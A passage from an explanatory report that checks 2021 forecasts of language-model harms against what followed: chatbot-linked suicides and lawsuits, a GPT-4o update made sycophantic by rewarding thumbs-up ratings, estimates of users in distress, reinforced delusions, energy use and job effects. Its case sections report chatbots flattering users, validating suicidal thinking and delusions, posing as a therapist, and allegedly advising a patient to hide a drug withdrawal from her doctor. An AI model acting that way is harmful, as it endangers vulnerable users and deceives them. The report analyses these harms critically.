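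Two examples in the report come closer to what happened later. In an invented dialogue, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. In a real test, medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered that they should. Weidinger and colleagues treated this answer as bad medical advice, in the same entry as wrong drug doses. Tamkin and colleagues reported that participants at the workshop on GPT-3 named a suicide hotline as a use that would be hard to manage safely.

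Dinan and colleagues came closest to forecasting these harms. They warned that the yea-sayer effect could lead a chatbot to agree with a user's statements about self-harm, and that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health. They also imagined a companion that always told people what they most wanted to hear, and asked whether governments should regulate it like a drug. The DeepMind report mentions the yea-sayer effect, but only for chatbots that agree with harmful stereotypes.

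Neither text discusses teenagers who confide in chatbots. Dinan and colleagues mention children only as an audience for unsuitable content, such as a news story saying that Santa Claus is dead, and they exclude users' relationships with chatbots from the scope of their paper. Weidinger and colleagues note that false information can make someone more confident in an unfounded opinion, but their concern is political polarisation, not a model that supports one person's delusion for weeks. They also exclude risks that depend on a specific application, which leaves out companion apps.

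### From Windsor Castle to the Character.AI settlement

On 25 December 2021, less than a month after the DeepMind report appeared, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Prosecutors said he had applied for military and police jobs earlier in 2021 to get close to the royal family. He didn't join Replika until December 2021, so the app probably encouraged a plan he already had.

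In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic roleplay from the app. Many users said their companion had become cold or turned into someone else, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka restored the feature for existing users in March. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it. The 2021 texts had warned that people might rely too much on a chatbot, but they did not warn that a company could hurt users by changing it.

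In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive if not for the chatbot. The case became widely known through her account, but no court examined it.

The first major lawsuit followed in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to fictional characters. According to Fortune (2026), Sewell had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that he had been struggling with his mental health. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She allowed Garcia to argue that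 the app was a defectively designed product, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

In January 2026, before the case went to trial, Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The judge's ruling made it easier for other families to sue, but the court never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

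### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

OpenAI denies causing his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blames his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That doesn't rule out the parents' account, since a chatbot can keep recommending a helpline and still give harmful replies. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is the most important admission in any of these cases because it concerns how the product works, although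 OpenAI did not concede that the weakness led to a death.

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concerned deaths, and the other three involved people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. Later suits also involve violence against others. One alleges that ChatGPT worsened the mental illness of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Another concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

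The evidence in these suits varies in strength. Hindustan Times describes a lawsuit by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

Many claims concern GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports a claim that GPT-4o planned a woman's withdrawal from her epilepsy drug and advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI says it has discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app on 13 February 2026.

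If its allegations are true, a lawsuit from October 2026 suggests that replacing GPT-4o did not solve the problem. The suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that he had used ChatGPT occasionally for almost three years, mostly for homework and hobbies, before he asked it about Stoic philosophy in January. His parents allege that over the next three months it reinforced dark ideas about life and death, although it had information that he was 15. They say that on 30 March, more than six weeks after GPT-4o had left the app, he asked it directly about ending his life.

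As of mid-October 2026, no court is known to have found that a chatbot caused a user's death. But the conversations that have become public show chatbots going along with suicidal thinking. That is enough to say that the DeepMind report gave too little weight to the risk, since its only example was a test conversation about medical advice. The report's list of risks also missed the particular danger to minors.

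### How an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The clearest public account of how it develops is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a GPT-4o update that reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

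OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The balance between signals therefore shapes how the model behaves. For two signals, a simplified version is

$$R = (1 - w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

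where $R$ is the total reward and $w$ is the weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if $w = 0.2$ | Total if $w = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest reply at the lower weight but flattery at the higher one, even though the main signal still scores honesty higher. OpenAI believes something like this happened with the update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

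The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model, as one would expect if training had rewarded it for pleasing them. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive, then began a full rollback on 28 April.

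Researchers already knew that language models could be sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, and that participants trusted the flattering replies more. Among the 2021 texts, DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* best describes the general problem, in its account of badly chosen training objectives.

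The withdrawn update can't explain all the cases in court. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model. The episode shows how training can make a model more sycophantic, but not how many people the added sycophancy harmed.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed possible signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

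| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of messages also includes less explicit signs that the share of users leaves out. OpenAI counted signs of an emergency, whatever the person wanted from ChatGPT, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for help with their mental health.

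These numbers are large because ChatGPT has so many users. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. To compare that with OpenAI's weekly figure, one has to know how many weeks of the year each person spends planning. If this number is $k$, the two rates match when

$$1.4\% \times \frac{k}{52} = 0.15\%, \quad \text{so } k \approx 5.6$$

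OpenAI's figure is higher than the survey data imply if planning typically lasts less than 5.6 weeks, and lower if it lasts longer. Nobody has good data on $k$. The calculation also assumes that everyone who is planning suicide tells ChatGPT, and it compares American adults with users around the world, including teenagers.

The comparison for psychosis is no more reliable. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, about four times the share of ChatGPT users OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. But many people with schizophrenia have no visible symptoms in a given week, and others would not discuss them with a chatbot, so the lower figure is not evidence that ChatGPT protects anyone.

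The estimates may also contain many false alarms. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people, close to OpenAI's estimate, and more than 70% of them would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in general terms, but its announcement gives no error rates.

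Even perfect counts would not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already unwell also use it. The same applies to deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at the average rate for the world's 8.2 billion people, the number of users dying each week would be

$$\frac{720{,}000}{52} \times \frac{0.8}{8.2} \approx 1{,}350$$

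Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot shortly before, even if ChatGPT has no effect on suicide. An estimate of how many based on the global suicide rate could be well off, because users are not a random sample of the world's population. Chat logs are more informative than timing because they show whether the model encouraged the person or tried to help.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies to difficult conversations from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about psychosis and other mental health problems, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time by automated scoring, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 released that August. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the 27% does not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other only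 71% to 77% of the time, which shows that a good reply is hard to define.

### Delusions in chat logs and medical records

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. By 2025 the press was calling such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions, often about a great discovery or a conscious machine, rather than the full range of psychotic symptoms.

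In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported in detail on Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of serious mental illness who spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to escape the delusion when he described it to Google's Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero.

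After weeks of conversation, ChatGPT was predicting its next words from text that mostly presented the theory as real, while Gemini started without that history. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse. The danger may therefore grow as a conversation gets longer, which a test of single replies would miss.

Doctors have described similar cases. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to it. She recovered with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed after stopping it, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily.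 Her chat logs showed the chatbot reinforcing her delusion, but with so many possible causes, the case cannot establish that the chatbot started it.

Olsen and colleagues (2026), including Østergaard, searched records up to mid-2025 for nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. This is probably an undercount, because staff had no particular reason to ask about chatbots. The records also can't show what would have happened to these patients without chatbots.

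In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published after the cut-off, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and did so more often in longer conversations. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so the study describes what happens in these conversations but doesn't measure how common they are.

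The DeepMind list did not include this harm. Chatbots have reinforced delusions, and chat logs show how. No one yet knows whether chatbots also cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Evidence of benefit

Dinan and colleagues asked how to judge a companion chatbot that comforted millions of people but harmed a few. There is some evidence that such chatbots comfort users. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They volunteered this, which makes it more striking, but the study had no comparison group. Such reports are as hard to verify as a family's belief that a chatbot caused a death.

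*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Its longest experiment lasted a week, so it provides little evidence about relationships that continue for months.

The strongest clinical evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. Part of the benefit may have come from simply receiving attention, since people on a waiting list know they are not being treated. Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations,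 and staff monitored its replies, so the result doesn't show that Replika or ChatGPT would work as well.

### Rules for companion chatbots

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The commission opened the inquiry to gather information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

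California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors using them.

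Companies have set their own age limits. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT so it could apply stricter settings to teenagers. These measures depend on identifying minors correctly and on acting when a conversation becomes dangerous. Mathias Habib's parents allege that OpenAI failed to act, and want it to keep children off ChatGPT until independent experts have verified that it is safe.

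## Energy, water and carbon

Training a language model uses electricity, and so does each answer it gives. Many data centres also evaporate fresh water to cool their computers. In 2021 Bender and colleagues emphasised the environmental impact of training. Weidinger and colleagues left training out of their report's scope and forecast that running the models could come to have a larger impact than training. They labelled this risk "observed" but wrote that robust data was lacking.

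### The cost of training

Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that developing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, or 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

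The 284-tonne figure that Bender and colleagues used was 88 times too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes. Most of the team worked at Google, which had developed the model. The original estimate had assumed that Google searched for the best design by testing full-size models in an average data centre, but Google had tested small models in a more efficient one. Bender and colleagues were still right that training could emit a lot of carbon. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken figure.

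The GPT-3 estimate is easy to check. Training took 10,000 chips 14.8 days. Each drew an average of 330 watts, including its share of the surrounding computer, and the data centre needed another 10% for cooling and other overheads:

$$10{,}000 \times (14.8 \times 24)\ \text{h} \times 0.33\ \text{kW} \times 1.10 \approx 1{,}289{,}000\ \text{kWh}$$

Apart from rounding, that matches the published 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh). An earlier outside estimate in *Carbontracker* (2020) works out at only 189 MWh, mainly because it assumed that the chips ran at top speed, while OpenAI measured less than a fifth of that speed. An outsider could therefore be wrong about GPT-3's energy use by a factor of seven, even knowing exactly how much computation it had needed.

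The warning that ever larger models would take more and more energy to train has proved correct. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2026), gives a reported figure of 310,000 MWh for training xAI's Grok 4, about 240 times as much as for GPT-3. Patterson and other Google researchers predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that total training emissions would level off and then fall this decade if everyone adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. That could still happen by 2030, but there was little sign of it by the end of 2025.

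### What one prompt uses

Patterson and colleagues give a simple formula for a model's carbon footprint:

$$C = (E_{\text{train}} + N \times E_{\text{prompt}}) \times I$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the energy used in training, $N$ is the number of prompts, $E_{\text{prompt}}$ is the energy used per prompt, and $I$ is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. In 2021 outsiders did not know $N$ or $E_{\text{prompt}}$ for any widely used chatbot, and the largest developers published almost nothing about energy per prompt until 2025.

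That August, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in reserve and data-centre overheads such as cooling each added 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gave a lower figure of 0.10 Wh.

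Sam Altman said in June that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how OpenAI had measured it. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for the largest models. Both figures are close to Google's. The French developer Mistral reported much higher carbon and water figures in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

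| Developer | What it counted | Electricity | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | not given | 0.3 mL |
| Mistral | A 400-token reply (roughly 300 words) | not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, partly because the companies count differently. Google takes credit for the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its reported emissions from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid. By Mistral's method, Google's prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure but still far less than Mistral's. Both carbon figures include some of the emissions from making the hardware. For water, Google counts only cooling at its data centres, while Mistral also includes manufacturing. Mistral's model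 may also need more energy for each reply, but the company did not publish that number.

Google's figures leave out training, outside networks, users' own devices, and requests for images or video. They also provide little information about the most demanding prompts. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the median prompt, 0.24 Wh. They chose this method because a few energy-intensive prompts would skew an overall average. Those prompts still add to Gemini's electricity use, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

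Google reported that its median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as it did a year later. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than double the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. His estimate is about ten times too high for 2025, but it may have been reasonable when he made it. Some of Google's improvement may have come from moving people to smaller models, which would lower the median sharply.

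### Reasoning and agents

A language model does a similar amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, so a longer output takes more energy. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. An agent, which is a model connected to tools, may run several times during a task as it plans, uses a tool and reads the result. A server normally saves energy by processing many prompts together, but long tasks involve long prompts, which take up more memory, so the server can process fewer at once and saves less energy.

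The Microsoft study estimates that long reasoning and agent tasks use more than ten times as much energy as an ordinary query. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that reasoning, agent and video tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. The multiple depends on the task and on what counts as a simple query.

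Ritchie calculates that a hundred text questions use about 30 Wh, which is as much electricity as the United States uses per person in just over a minute. Ritchie also calculates that someone who gives an agent 24 tasks a day, at an assumed 100 Wh each, uses 2.4 kWh, about 7% of daily US electricity use per person, or one cycle of a tumble dryer.

### Does use cost more than training?

Weidinger and colleagues expected that companies might spend more energy, money and time on running models than on training them. They cited Amazon's cloud business, which attributed 90% of its machine-learning demand to running models, and the AI chipmaker Nvidia, which gave a figure of 80–90%. Both figures date from 2019, before GPT-3, and describe machine learning in general.

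Dividing GPT-3's training energy by Google's figure for a prompt gives a rough comparison:

$$\frac{1.287 \times 10^9\ \text{Wh}}{0.24\ \text{Wh}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^9$$

Training GPT-3 therefore used as much energy as 5.4 billion prompts. Ritchie's article implies that ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which would use as much energy as GPT-3's training in just over two days. The time would be very different for Grok 4's training.

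| Training run | Energy | Equivalent prompts at 0.24 Wh | Time at 2.5 billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 5.4 billion | 2 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310,000 MWh | 1.3 trillion | 17 months |

The calculation combines the training energy of an OpenAI or xAI model with Google's energy per prompt and ChatGPT's traffic, so it does not describe any single model. With OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt, the times fall to a day and a half for the OpenAI model and about a year for Grok 4. Even so, a developer may well replace a model like Grok 4 before ordinary text prompts have used as much energy as its training did.

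Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing to run its models in 2024 and $5 billion on computing for research and development. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments and other research. Running the models therefore cost over three times as much as the final training runs, but much less than research and development as a whole. These figures exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

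Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion running models and $4.1 billion developing them in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent more on development than on running models. Running models accounted for about 26% of OpenAI's computing costs and 40% of Anthropic's, far below the 80–90% that Weidinger and colleagues cited. At Google, running models took more than half of all machine-learning energy by 2022, but that included services such as search, with billions of users.

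The forecast has proved partly correct. Running a popular model can cost more than its final training run, but language-model companies with published figures still spent more on development as a whole than on running their models. Spending is an imperfect measure of energy use, though computing costs and electricity use tend to rise together.

### Electricity and emissions in total

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) put the electricity use of all data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. In 2025 their use rose by 17% to 485 TWh. AI-focused data centres accounted for about three quarters of the increase, as their use grew by 50% to 155 TWh.

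The 155 TWh figure for AI's electricity use is an estimate. Data centres can run AI alongside other work, and companies rarely disclose what their machines are doing, so the IEA works from shipments of servers and the power they draw. On this basis, Ritchie estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

The share due to language models is much less certain. Ritchie describes an IEA calculation that assumes 10 billion text queries a day at 1 Wh each, both generous figures. Those queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. The rest went to some mix of training, video, AI summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising, translation and business software, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end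 of 2025, so ChatGPT can account for only a small part of the total.

Weidinger and colleagues warned that running language models could create a "significant environmental burden". This warning has proved partly correct. AI has become a large and fast-growing user of electricity, but no one can say how much of that electricity language models use.

In its April 2026 report, the IEA expected emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* forecasts a 70% rise by 2030, according to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent*. By 2030, the agency expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal about half for China's AI data centres. By August 2026, companies had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants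 linked to US data centres, almost the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, though developers may never build many of them.

The accounting choice that affects Google's prompt figure also makes company reports hard to compare. Google's emissions per unit of electricity fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024 when it took credit for clean energy, but the fall was only 6% on the grids that supply its data centres. Google also reported lower total emissions from electricity in 2024, although it used more electricity. Microsoft said in 2025 that its total emissions, including those of its suppliers, were 23% higher than in 2020, and gave the growth of AI and cloud computing as one cause. Neither company reports how much of its total emissions come from language models.

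### Power bills, water and air near data centres

Data centres cluster in a few places, so they can use a large share of the local electricity supply even if their share of the world's is small. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie.

TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA has found no consistent link between data-centre growth and higher electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can help pay for it and reduce other people's bills. Prices are more likely to rise where utilities have to build power stations and lines and spread the cost across all customers. In the grid region that includes Virginia, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power-station capacity for 2025–26 to existing and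 expected data centres, including many that do not run AI.

Data centres' water use is small globally but can matter a great deal locally. Google's data centres consume an average of 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, AI-focused data centres worldwide would have consumed about 180 million cubic metres in 2025, less than 0.01% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year. This estimate excludes water used at power stations and chip factories. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, but that was before ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how much language models added. Google plans to cool new data centres in the driest areas with air, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. There is too little public data to grade the DeepMind report's warning about water.

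The best-known dispute over air pollution concerns xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company trained Grok. xAI powered it partly with gas turbines, which emit smog-forming pollutants. In spring 2025 campaigners counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. None had an air-pollution permit at the time, but the county health department approved 15 that July. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industrial pollution. How much the turbines have harmed residents' health is still disputed.

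The local pollution in Memphis partly bears out the claim by Bender and colleagues that environmental harm falls unequally. They had written that marginalised people in rich countries were also the most likely to live with pollution. Their examples from the Maldives and Sudan depend on climate change, and nobody can trace a particular flood to language models, so the climate part of their claim can't be graded.

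### Cheaper prompts, higher totals

Weidinger and colleagues warned that making training more efficient might not save energy, because developers could respond by training larger models. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. They applied the argument only to training, but it also applies to the energy used to answer prompts.

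Efficiency and total consumption have certainly risen together. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold improvement applied to all their work, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold:

$$\frac{1.5}{1/10} = 15$$

This is only an illustration, because people also moved to more demanding tasks, and a video is not equivalent to a few thousand text prompts.

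The paradox also requires that efficiency caused the extra use. Showing this would require knowing how much electricity AI would have used if each task still needed as much energy as before. Demand also grew because models became more capable and investors were willing to pay for expansion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Efficiency probably contributed, since a search engine could hardly afford to add AI summaries to ordinary searches if each summary used 8 Wh. The warning about efficiency was partly right, in that total energy use rose even though each task used much less, but nobody has shown how much of the increase was caused by efficiency.

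Someone worried about the climate has little reason to avoid asking a chatbot a text question, because each one uses little energy. But text questions account for only a few per cent of AI's electricity, so the energy used by a single prompt, the usual evidence that AI's footprint is trivial, is a poor guide to the total. Grid planners have to prepare for data centres whatever they are used for. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. They would account for about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, but as much as half of the growth in the United States.

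## Jobs and creative work

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to take over some paid tasks, such as answering customers' questions, translating documents and writing code. They called the effects difficult to forecast. They expected some people to lose their jobs but thought the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term was relatively low. They worried more about inequality, because language models might create few well-paid research jobs and many badly paid jobs checking a model's output. People who kept their jobs might find the work faster, more monotonous and more tightly controlled.

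### Young workers in exposed occupations

There was no mass unemployment by the end of 2025, and most of the dispute is about young people. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

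$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} - 1 \approx -0.19$$

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened after the cut-off. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the fall in more exposed ones, so total employment in the age group fell by about 2%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

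The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from data on how people use Claude. Their employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had Claude do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where users mainly worked with Claude. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

Other explanations remain possible. According to Fortune, Google economists blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, although the measure of sensitivity may suit construction better than office work. Adjusting for education halved the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment could remove the effect of pandemic disruption to schooling, or it could hide a real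 effect of AI, since language models may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. They have since fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap, since it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. In the government's American Community Survey, it was only 2 points and not clearly different from zero.

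Two other studies found no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots had not changed the workers' pay or hours, and the estimates excluded average changes of more than 2%. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the mix of occupations in the United States 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Neither result rules out the gap for young Americans. The Danish data end in 2024, when the gap was smaller, and a fall in employment among people in their early twenties would hardly change the national mix of jobs.

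The judgement that mass unemployment was unlikely has held up. The expectation of some job losses has been partly borne out. Hiring of young people has fallen in the occupations one would expect, but nobody has established how much of the fall is due to language models.

### Customer service and translation

The DeepMind report cited two projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to show that some occupations would fare better than others. The bureau expected customer-service employment to decline by 2029 as companies automated the work, but it expected demand for translators to rise rapidly, partly because translation software was limited. The table compares those projections with the bureau's later figures, which are rounded.

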